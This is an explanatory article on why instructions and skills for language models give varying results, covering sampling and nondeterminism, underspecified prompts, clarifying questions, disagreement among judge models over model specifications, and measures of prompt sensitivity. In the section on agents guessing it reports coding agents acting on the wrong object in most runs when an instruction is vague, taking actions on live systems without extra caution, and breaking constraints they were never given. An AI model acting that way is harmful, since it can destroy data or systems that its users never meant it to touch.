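# Writing Reliable Instructions and Skills for Language Models: Ambiguity, Wording and Testing

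## What is an instruction to a language model, and when is it reliable?

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly estimating what is likely to come next and adding a small piece. Chatbots and coding assistants are built on these models, and people steer them by writing text such as a question, a list of rules or a page of company procedure. The *prompt* is all the text a model receives before it answers. An instruction is any part of the prompt that someone included to change what the model does.

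The same instruction to a language model can produce the right result on one attempt and the wrong one on the next, even when nothing else has changed. Instructions therefore don't behave like programs or memos to a colleague, although they look like them.

### From text to the next token

A model works on *tokens*: words, parts of words or punctuation marks, from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, follow one step of the process in a toy example. A customer has written about a refund, and a support agent must act. (An *agent* is a model that works in steps, using tools such as a database or a command line. The software around it, which supplies the tools and runs the loop, is its *harness*.) The toy vocabulary has four candidates for the next token: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, deny the request.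 The model computes a raw score for each, here 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Every token already in the prompt can influence these scores. A formula called softmax then turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of candidate i, and T is a setting called the *temperature*. When T is 1, looking up the order has a probability of 64%, escalation 20%, clarification 14% and denial 2%. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation.

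Now suppose the developer adds a rule that refund disputes go to a human, and the rule raises the score for escalation from 1.35 to 4. The probability of escalation rises from 20% to 78%. Even with an instruction this strong, more than one attempt in five still begins some other way. Real instructions can push the figure much closer to 100%, but the mechanism is the same. The instruction remains text and only shifts the probabilities that the model computes afresh for every token, whereas a compiler translates each statement in a program into fixed operations.

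### The forms instructions take

The simplest instruction is a request typed for a single task. A product's developer, by contrast, writes a *system prompt* once, and it comes before every conversation.

Programmers who work with agents also keep *context files*, which are standing instructions for a code repository that the harness loads at the start of every task. Many tools use the file name AGENTS.md; Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, uses CLAUDE.md. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* says that the harness delivers the file as a user message after the system prompt, as "context, not enforced configuration", with no guarantee of strict compliance. If two rules contradict each other, the model may follow either. For an action that must happen every time, Anthropic recommends hooks, which are commands that the harness runs at fixed moments, whatever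 the model generates. Similarly, a permission setting that blocks a folder is much more reliable than an instruction not to touch it, because ordinary software enforces the setting.

A *skill* is a folder of instructions that an agent loads only when a task needs it. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* recommends writing one when a section of a context file has grown from a fact into a procedure. Anthropic developed the format and released it as an open standard called Agent Skills, which other companies' agents now use too. The files can move between products, but Griffiths (2026) cautions in *Build once, run on any agent* that tools and permissions remain specific to each host.

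Here is an invented skill for an office that pays suppliers. The folder holds three files:

```
invoice-check/
├── SKILL.md
├── scripts/extract_lines.py
└── references/currency.md
```

And this is the whole of SKILL.md:

```
---
name: invoice-check
description: Checks supplier invoices against purchase orders
  and lists mismatches. Use when the user uploads an invoice
  or asks whether a bill is correct.
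---

1. Run scripts/extract_lines.py on the invoice. It prints
   every line item and the total.
2. Find the purchase order with the same number in orders/.
   If there is none, stop and report that.
3. List each item whose quantity or price differs.
4. If the invoice is in a foreign currency, read
   references/currency.md before comparing prices.
```

The lines between the dashes are metadata. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. The description should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The body follows the metadata and can take any form. Public skills tend to be longer than this one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, collected 138,133 public skills and found a median body of 169 lines, or 687 words.

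An agent loads the folder in three stages. At start-up, the harness puts only each installed skill's name and description into the prompt, using about 100 tokens per skill. When a user uploads an invoice, the model should generate a command that opens SKILL.md, which adds the file's body to the prompt. The specification recommends keeping the body under 5,000 tokens. The agent loads the remaining files only when they are needed, so it does not load currency.md for an invoice in the local currency.

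The harness loads the descriptions automatically, but opening SKILL.md and using the remaining files depend on tokens that the model generates, so either step can go wrong. If the description doesn't make clear that the skill fits the task, the body never loads, however good it is. Zhang and colleagues' automated checks found no guidance on when to use the skill in 52.3% of the files. Once a script is running, its steps don't depend on generated tokens. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a program that extracts the fields from a PDF form. The agent can run it without loading its code into the prompt, and the same form yields the same fields every time. Whether the model runs the script is still probabilistic.

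### Why identical runs differ

Results vary for several reasons, which need different remedies. Two identical attempts can differ by chance. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can shift the scores, which researchers call *prompt sensitivity*. A prompt can leave out a requirement, so that inconsistent behaviours all satisfy it (*underspecification*). It can also contain more instructions than the model can follow at once. Finally, the model itself may change, sometimes without notice. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers may put a new version behind an old name. Chance needs explaining first because it makes the effects of all the other causes harder to measure.

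Most of it comes from the random draw, and temperature controls how much. Hydari and Iqbal recompute their example at three settings:

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

At temperature zero, the software takes the top-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. The output should then repeat exactly, but in practice it often doesn't. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B, an open model, the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

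The underlying cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The order changes because a server processes users' requests together in batches whose size varies with traffic, and the software splits its sums differently for different batch sizes. Thinking Machines Lab showed that repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one graphics processor gives identical results every time, so the variation isn't explained by the common theory that parallel processor cores add numbers in whatever order they finish. Different batch sizes change the tokens' scores very slightly, which is enough to swap two tokens that are nearly tied, and the model then generates everything afterwards from a different text.

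*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured these movements in four small open models. The movements were significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. If that holds for larger models, an instruction that makes the intended step almost certain also protects it from rounding noise.

Engineers can remove this source of variation. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 Feynman texts came out the same. The rewritten operations were slower, and in a separate test a batch of requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) added this fix to SGLang, an open-source program for running models, and newer methods such as LLM-42 and CoRun have the same aim. But most people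 who write instructions rent a model over the internet and cannot choose how the provider runs it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before an answer, don't let users set the temperature. These models are also especially sensitive to rounding. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, small differences in their early tokens can lead to different chains of reasoning.

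Much of this variation is harmless. Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) sensibly argues that runs need to match only in the properties that matter to the process they serve, not word for word.

Variation is less likely to be harmless in an agent, because its tokens become actions. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects customers whose status is "active" in one *run* (one complete attempt at one task) and "active" or "pending" in another. The queries differ by only a few tokens, but every later step uses a different list of customers. Small risks also add up. If an agent makes 50 consequential choices and each goes as intended 99% of the time, independently of the rest, all 50 go as intended in only 61% of runs. Live web pages, databases and clocks also change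 between runs, whatever the temperature setting.

Results can vary widely between runs of the same task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on another. *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of web development, includes two configurations that are identical up to the end of the first attempt. Both ran at temperature zero, yet 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one and failed in the other.

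Average scores hide most of this variation between runs. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of one mid-range configuration had nearly the same overall score, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others.

Chance does not decide the result on every task. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding model attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, so chance made a difference on the other 35. Those 35 are probably near the limit of the model's ability, where a better instruction could help most.

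Some newer models' scores still vary between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026) found Claude Fable 5's scores very steady over three full evaluations, while those of Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 varied about six times as much. Three repeats give only a rough estimate of this variation. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that consistency had improved little even as accuracy rose.

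### What counts as reliable

Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from success. For each task, they compute (2p − 1)², where p is the *pass rate*, the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An invoice skill that always compares the wrong column would be perfectly consistent, so an instruction needs a stricter standard than consistency.

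An instruction is reliable if it produces the intended behaviour across repeated runs, varied inputs and harmless rewording, and does so better than a stated alternative. For the invoice skill, varied inputs would include a scanned page and an invoice with no order number. Harmless rewording matters because a colleague will eventually tidy the text, and users will phrase their requests differently. The alternative might be last month's version of the skill, or no skill at all. Without this comparison, an author can easily credit the skill for work the model would have done correctly anyway.

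A single good output is weak evidence that an instruction is reliable. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a set of planning and optimisation problems, includes three identical runs of one agent, the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro inside Claude Code. Of 32 easy tasks, the agent solved 18 at least once but only 7 all three times. It succeeded in 38 of 96 runs (39.6%), and 17 of those successes were on tasks it failed in another run. Someone who stopped testing after one success would therefore have had a 45% chance of having seen a task the agent did not solve reliably. One success was even weaker evidence on the hard tasks, where 11 of the 14 successes were on tasks the agent failed in another run.

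Comparing two options by one run each is no safer, because chance affects both results. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had three coding agents improve the same flight-delay predictor, 52 times each on a smaller model and 52 times each on a larger one from the same family. The larger model was better on average by 7.1 standard errors, far too much to be luck. Yet when one run from each model was compared, the smaller model did better 28% of the time. Two versions of an instruction often differ by less than two models do, so finding the better version requires running both repeatedly on the same tasks.

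## What happens when an instruction leaves something open?

Suppose a consultant pastes a project report and a chain of emails into a chatbot and types "Summarise this for the client". The instruction looks clear, yet its text allows several results that the consultant might reject:

| What is open | Kind of gap | Results the text allows |
|---|---|---|
| "this" | ambiguity | a summary of the report, of the emails, or of both |
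| "for the client" | ambiguity | a letter to the client, or a text that the client will send to somebody else |
| length, and internal cost estimates | underspecification | one paragraph or two pages, with the estimates or without them |
| what to do if the emails mention another customer | conditional requirement | a summary that repeats the other customer's name, or one that omits it |

An instruction is ambiguous when a phrase in it has more than one reading, and underspecified when it omits a requirement. Writers easily forget requirements that matter only in some cases, because most of the documents they try never trigger them. Rereading the instruction can expose an ambiguous phrase, but not a requirement that was never written down.

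### What models fill in

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. The tasks were explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. For each task, they drew up 20 plausible requirements from published prompts, a model's list of possible failures and the errors in trial outputs. They kept each requirement that at least one of three people marked as important.

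Each test prompt included 10 of the 20 requirements and omitted the rest, rotated so that every requirement appeared equally often. Scripts and model judges (language models that grade another model's output) checked the outputs against all 20. People who graded a sample of the same outputs agreed with the model judges 95.6% of the time.

Yang and colleagues found that omitting a requirement from the prompt lowered the share of outputs that met it by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by 93.1 points in the worst case. They say a model has guessed a requirement if it meets it at least 98% of the time without being told, which happened in 41.1% of cases. Models guessed 70.7% of format requirements, such as opening with a high-level summary, but only 22.9% of conditional ones, such as warning a traveller about the weather. This is probably because many tasks share the same format conventions,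 so developers train models to follow them, while special cases are hard to predict from the prompt.

A model's guesses are also unreliable. Success on unstated requirements varied across prompts with a standard deviation of 8.9 points, more than twice that for stated requirements, and a model that guesses correctly can stop doing so after an update.

People are not very good at telling which requirements they need to state. Of the requirements taken from developers' existing prompts, models met 65.2% even when the prompt left them out. Our consultant would probably ask for bullet points, which the model might well produce anyway, and forget to mention the other customer.

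Stating every requirement leaves less open, but models may then miss a larger share of them. When a prompt stated just one requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19 in the same prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B, a smaller open model. Some requirements conflicted with each other, but models also missed some that had no obvious conflict. GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples, for instance, fell by 81.3 percentage points.

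### Choosing what to state

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to let software choose. One version treats each requirement as a switch, r_i, which is 1 if the prompt states the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The software then looks for the best setting of all the switches:

r* = argmax f(r), where r = (r_1, …, r_n)

Here f(r) is the average success rate over all the requirements, including those the prompt leaves out. A requirement that the model meets by default can therefore be left out without lowering f(r), and leaving it out may help the model with the others. With 19 switches there are 524,288 possible prompts, far too many to test. A method called Bayesian optimisation tests a few, then uses their scores to pick promising ones to test next. The search was limited to nine prompts.

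A second version, COPRO-R, keeps an existing optimiser's method of having a model propose new wordings, but scores them by the same average. The resulting prompts put related requirements together and in a more logical order, and sometimes drop a few. Yang and colleagues tried both versions on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Prompt | Explaining code | Travel advice | Product descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 19 requirements | 75.4% | 80.3% | 83.5% |
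| Software chooses what to state | 77.3% | 81.0% | 92.2% |
| Software rewrites the prompt | 84.2% | 81.1% | 91.3% |

The two versions gained 4.8 points on average. The version that chooses what to state gained 3.8 points and used about 43% fewer tokens, while the version that rewrites gained 5.8. Yang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, but that seems too strong for travel advice, where neither version gained a full point. Differences that small are within the normal spread between prompts.

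Using an average as the target also gives a missing visa warning the same weight as a missing bullet point, so an author who uses such a tool should keep any requirement whose breach would be serious, even if the search recommends dropping it.

### Do newer models cope better?

The models in that experiment date from 2024 and early 2025. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4 Pro. It addresses the same problem but isn't a replication, because the models worked as agents on tasks with many steps.

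Each of 48 tasks came in a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or a constraint was either ambiguous or missing. Context here means things like which data source to use, and a constraint might be a ban on opening certain files. With four harnesses and three repeats, this made 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and also obeyed its constraints:

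| Information given | Finished | Obeyed constraints | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

In the last row, the tasks included tools that broke the unstated rule, and agents were scored on a rule they had never received. The score of zero in 2,880 runs therefore doesn't estimate how often agents break unstated rules in ordinary work. But the agents finished as often as they did with complete instructions, so a missing constraint can be invisible in the result.

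A gap in an instruction can also be hard to notice in a research report. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), leaving one key detail out of a query often lowered the share of the user's needs that an agent's report covered, but did not significantly change the accuracy of its citations. A report could therefore answer slightly the wrong question even if the user checked every source and found no problems.

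If an instruction produces different results when run several times, it may leave something open. But the results often agree even when the instruction is unclear. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), models wrote ten programs for each of a set of deliberately incomplete Python exercises. Depending on the model, all ten programs behaved identically on 50.3% to 73.0% of the exercises. The model had settled on one reading, which wasn't necessarily the intended one. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that an instruction is clear.

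Less detail is not always worse. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) lists 54 cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 failed a programming problem as originally worded but solved a vaguer version. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, since the same model can fail a prompt on one run and pass it on another. Still, they are a reason to test whether extra detail helps.

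### When the guess becomes an action

A wrong guess in a summary wastes a few minutes of the consultant's time, but an agent with access to a company's servers can do more damage. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 69 routine maintenance tasks, such as deleting stale branches of code or rolling back a release, and worded each one in 32 ways. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the object, and how far a mistake would spread. Five combinations of model and harness then attempted the tasks on simulated systems without human approval.

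Vagueness about the object mattered most. When the instruction named a unique object and the agent acted, it did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs. When the instruction used a phrase that fitted several objects, like "the old one", that fell to 8.6%, and agents acted on a wrong object in 75.1% of runs. Vagueness about the action lowered the rate less, from 50.9% to 29.4%. In the consultant's request, "the client" is the dangerous phrase if the agent can send email and the firm has more than one client.

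Agents were hardly more cautious when a mistake could do more harm. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would affect a shared or live system. The models were fairly small or cheap, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, so stronger models may do better. But an author shouldn't count on an agent to stop just because a command is dangerous.

### Asking instead of guessing

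A model can also ask the user about what an instruction leaves open. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 500 real bug reports. GPT-4o shortened each report, removing important details. Another model, which had the full report, played the user and could answer questions. Coding agents worked from the full report, the short one alone, or the short one with an instruction to ask questions.

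Asking questions raised the share of faults the agents fixed by up to 74% compared with using the short report alone. By asking, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of the performance it had with the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B recovered 54%. The agents almost never asked unless they were instructed to.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues then mixed full and short reports and let the agents decide when to ask a question. They counted a decision as correct if the agent asked about a short report or went ahead with a full one. Claude Sonnet 4 decided correctly 74% of the time when told that it could ask if anything was unclear, and 89% of the time when told that asking was critical to success. But the stronger wording also led Claude Sonnet 3.5 to ask unnecessary questions on 36% of the full reports, and DeepSeek-V2 to ask less than before. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the wording. An author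 who adds "ask if anything is unclear" therefore needs to test the line on the model they plan to use.

Later models ask more often, though how often varies by model. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave models incomplete office tasks and a tool for asking questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, they were on average 43% and 50% of the way through their work, respectively, by which time an agent may have done a lot of work based on a wrong assumption.

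The harness also affects how often a model asks for clarification. Ji and colleagues found that Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside Codex and in 10.5% inside another harness, OpenCode. They suspect that Codex makes the option to ask more prominent.

Asking has a price, because somebody must answer. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, score agents on both sides of the trade-off. Each task hides three to five gaps, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that gives no time limit. Recall is the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolve, and precision is the share of its questions that address a gap. The score combines the two:

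Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four out of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, and scores 14.5%. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 57.5%. It solved 90.7% of these tasks at least once in three attempts when it had all the information, and 39.3% when it had to decide what to ask. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3%. The conditions are harsh because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could hardly ever solve by guessing.

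A model often can't ask all its questions at the start, because many gaps become apparent only during the work. The ambiguity of "quick", for example, may not be apparent until the model reads a column of times. Trinh and colleagues tested this by giving Opus 4.6 the task description without access to the database. It resolved 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had access.

Questions asked before work starts can still make up for much of what an instruction leaves out, if the agent has material to inspect. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from real freelance software jobs, each worth at least $4,000. Agents could look through the project files and question a simulated client, but only before they started to build. GPT-5.6 Luna's software passed all its tests on 6% of tasks when it asked no questions, 49% when it asked questions, and 75% when it had the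 complete requirements from the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. The best of nine models, GPT-6 Astra, reached 67% after asking. The agents were explicitly told to clarify critical details, so these results show what asking can achieve but are weak evidence of how often an agent would ask unprompted.

Asking questions helps an agent least when the missing information is a constraint it has no reason to suspect. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every agent that asked had received full information, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% where the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% where a constraint was missing. An agent that doesn't know what to produce has an obvious question to ask, but it has no reason to ask about a forbidden folder that looks like any other. Instruction writers should therefore write constraints down first.

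A model can also state an assumption and carry on, for example by opening the summary with "I have left out the emails". The note takes a few seconds to read and shows the reader what the model guessed, which is often enough for a draft. It doesn't help if an agent has already deleted a database based on the assumption.

The consultant's instruction might now read:

```
Summarise the attached report in a letter to Northfield
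Council, our client. Use the emails as background only.
Leave out our internal cost estimates. If the report or the
emails mention another customer, ask me before you write.
Save the letter as a draft. Do not send it.
```

This version names the objects and states the constraints, including the conditional one. It doesn't specify the length or the layout, because the model will probably choose something acceptable and the consultant can see at a glance if it hasn't.

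### The same gap in rules for a model's conduct

AI companies face this problem on a much larger scale. They write long documents, called constitutions or model specifications, about how their models should behave, and use them in training. Often a model judge checks whether an answer complies with the document, so the training also leaves open whatever the document doesn't settle.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps by generating more than 300,000 requests that set two reasonable values against each other. One request was for a thrilling story, with no moral lesson, about teenage shoplifters. They gave the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and had another model score each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. The answers diverged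 widely on more than 70,000 requests.

That number alone is weak evidence about any particular document, because the requests were meant to be divisive and the four companies train their models on different text. Zhang and colleagues found stronger evidence by checking five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own Model Spec. All five answers failed the check on 1.1% of randomly sampled requests, and on 5.1% of requests where the models disagreed strongly. When the answers differ widely and all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. This was true in some cases, where one principle required the model to assume good intentions and another required it to avoid the possible harm.

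The three models acting as judges also disagreed, although they read the same specification and the same 5,000 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 48.1% of the answers as problematic, o3 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. Any two of them agreed between 67.5% and 76.8% of the time. Their kappa was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Most of these disagreements came from different readings of the text, not carelessness. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change and got one. The model o3 rated the answer as compliant because nothing in the course was false, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated it as breaking the rule on factual accuracy because it left out established science. The specification didn't settle whether an omission can be inaccurate, and people could disagree about that too.

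### Borrowing from the law

Courts have long had to apply general words to unforeseen cases, and some researchers have tried to borrow their methods. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) had five open models judge whether real chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that an answer should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was above 85%. This rule is hard to apply to an answer about spreadsheets, so some of the disagreement is probably about whether a rule applies at all.

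He and colleagues measure disagreement by entropy:

D = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of judges that give verdict y. With natural logarithms, D is 0 when all five judges agree, 0.50 when they split four to one and 0.67 when they split three to two. He and colleagues tried two ways to lower the average D over many conversations.

The first way was to tell every judge how to interpret a rule. Lawyers use maxims called canons of construction for this, as well as broader approaches such as keeping to the literal words or following their purpose. He and colleagues turned 12 of these into prompts and tested them on the five most disputed rules. Judges without this guidance disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on every rule. Which canon helped depended on the rule. The second way, which also reduced disagreement, was to rewrite a rule repeatedly until a judge reached more similar verdicts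 under all 12 ways of reading it.

The surrounding rules also affect how a model interprets a rule. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six judge models 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's specification, first one at a time and then all together. Almost every significant change was towards leniency. In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old, and the chatbot recommended trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but not when given all 57.

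With all 57 rules, the verdict on the whole set contradicted the separate verdicts in 40–80% of conversations, compared with 10–30% for sets of two. Part of that rise occurs because each extra rule adds another chance for a mismatch. It is also unclear which verdict is right. Lawyers often read a provision in light of those around it, and a judge that does the same may be reading correctly. Liao and colleagues object that the rules' author can't see this adjustment, so a rule meant to be absolute may become a preference without the author knowing.

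More detailed text helps up to a point. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled conversations using long written definitions, and 191 disagreements remained. In most of the disagreements that people checked, each model had cited a different, real provision of the document. To settle such a case, a person first had to decide how suspicious to be of the user, which the document had left open.

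### Is some openness useful?

Gaps aren't always mistakes. He et al. accept that vague language can be a sensible way to deal with an uncertain future. A speed limit of 50 km/h is easy to apply but too high for an icy road, while "drive at a safe speed" covers ice, fog and conditions the legislator never imagined. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) also cites an old argument that the gaps can never be closed completely. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that canons of interpretation are themselves general rules in ordinary words, so they need interpreting too.

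In law, though, open wording comes with institutions that keep it in check.

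## How much does the wording change the result?

Three people in an accounts office use the same model to check invoices. One types "Does this invoice match its order?", another types "Is this invoice consistent with the purchase order?", and the third prefers "Compare the invoice with its order. Do they agree?" All three want the same thing, and no version includes a requirement that the others omit. The results can still differ. In this invented example, the model checks ten invoices with each wording, and a person marks every verdict as right (✓) or wrong (✗):

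| Wording | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 60% |
| B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 60% |
| C | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | 70% |

### Measuring prompt sensitivity

The simplest measure is the spread between the best and the worst wording:

spread = max A_i − min A_i

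Here A_i is the accuracy with wording i, so the spread is 10 percentage points. Trying more wordings can only widen it, which makes a spread over a hundred wordings hard to compare with one over five. The standard deviation depends less on the number of wordings:

σ = √( (1/n) Σ (A_i − Ā)² )

Ā is the average accuracy and n the number of wordings. For the invoices, σ is 4.7 points.

Both measures start from averages, which can hide differences between wordings as well as between runs. Wordings A and B are equally accurate, but they lead to different verdicts on four of the ten invoices. Switching from A to B corrects the verdicts on invoices 7 and 8 but makes those on 5 and 6 wrong.

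Comparing the results item by item, with the chance-corrected measure kappa, avoids this mistake. For two wordings, the usual version is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A and B agree on six of the ten invoices, so the observed agreement p_o is 0.6. Two unrelated sets of verdicts that are each 60% accurate would both be right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time, so the expected agreement p_e is 0.52. That gives a kappa of 0.17, not far above chance. Fleiss' kappa, a variant, handles three or more wordings. A cruder measure is the number of items that get the same verdict under every wording, which here is five out of ten.

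A master's thesis, Sadrieh (2026), *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, puts a number on how much the averages hide. The global span is the spread defined above. The local span takes the gap between the best and worst score for each item separately, then averages those gaps. The two combine into an interaction fraction:

interaction fraction = 1 − global span / local span

Half of the invoices change between right and wrong, so the local span is 50 points. The global span is 10 points, which makes the fraction 80%. Sadrieh found an average fraction of 54% across 11 language tasks and four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. More than half of the variation in individual answers therefore did not show up in a comparison of the best and worst wordings. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, the fraction was only 15%, because a few wordings were bad for nearly every item.

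Sadrieh also reports the variation over only the items that the model solves with at least one wording, so that consistent failures, like the one on invoice 10, don't count in the model's favor.

Anyone who tests several models in order to choose one also needs to know whether the wording changes their order. Spearman's rank correlation measures this:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_k² / (K(K² − 1))

K is the number of models, and d_k is the difference between model k's ranks under two wordings. With four models, ρ is 1 if the order stays the same, 0.8 if the top two swap places, and −1 if the order reverses. With many wordings, researchers average ρ over all pairs of wordings.

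### Is it the model or the scoring?

Early studies found that small changes to a prompt could have large effects. Sadrieh reports that Sclar and colleagues changed only features such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and found that scores differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning. Mizrahi and colleagues paraphrased the instructions for 39 tasks, tested 20 models, and found that the paraphrases changed which models ranked highest. Larger models didn't seem to be less sensitive to wording. Cao and colleagues found that the standard deviation of scores across prompts was slightly higher for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 than for the 7-billion one, and the larger model's worst prompt scored 45 points below its best.

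In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) suspected that much of this variation came from the scoring. On multiple-choice tests, a traditional scoring script often takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, without using a written answer. On open questions, it may look for a fixed pattern or count the words shared with a reference answer. The script can therefore mark a correct answer wrong if a new wording leads the model to express it differently.

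To test this, Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 wordings each. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They scored the results the traditional way where they could, and then with a model judge. They gave the judge the question, the correct answer and the tested model's response, and used it to check whether the two answers meant the same thing.

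On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across wordings under the traditional scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Guessing among four options would give 0.25, and it is hard to believe that a model that gets 90% right with one wording does no better than guessing with another. When the judge scored the answers, the standard deviation fell to 0.005.

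The judge also made rankings more stable, though not equally on every test. The first two columns of figures here give the average rank correlation for the four open models. The last column comes from people who graded Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions per test, and gives the share of questions whose correctness was the same under all 12 wordings:

| Test | Rank correlation, traditional scoring | Rank correlation, model judge | Questions with unchanged correctness |
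|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

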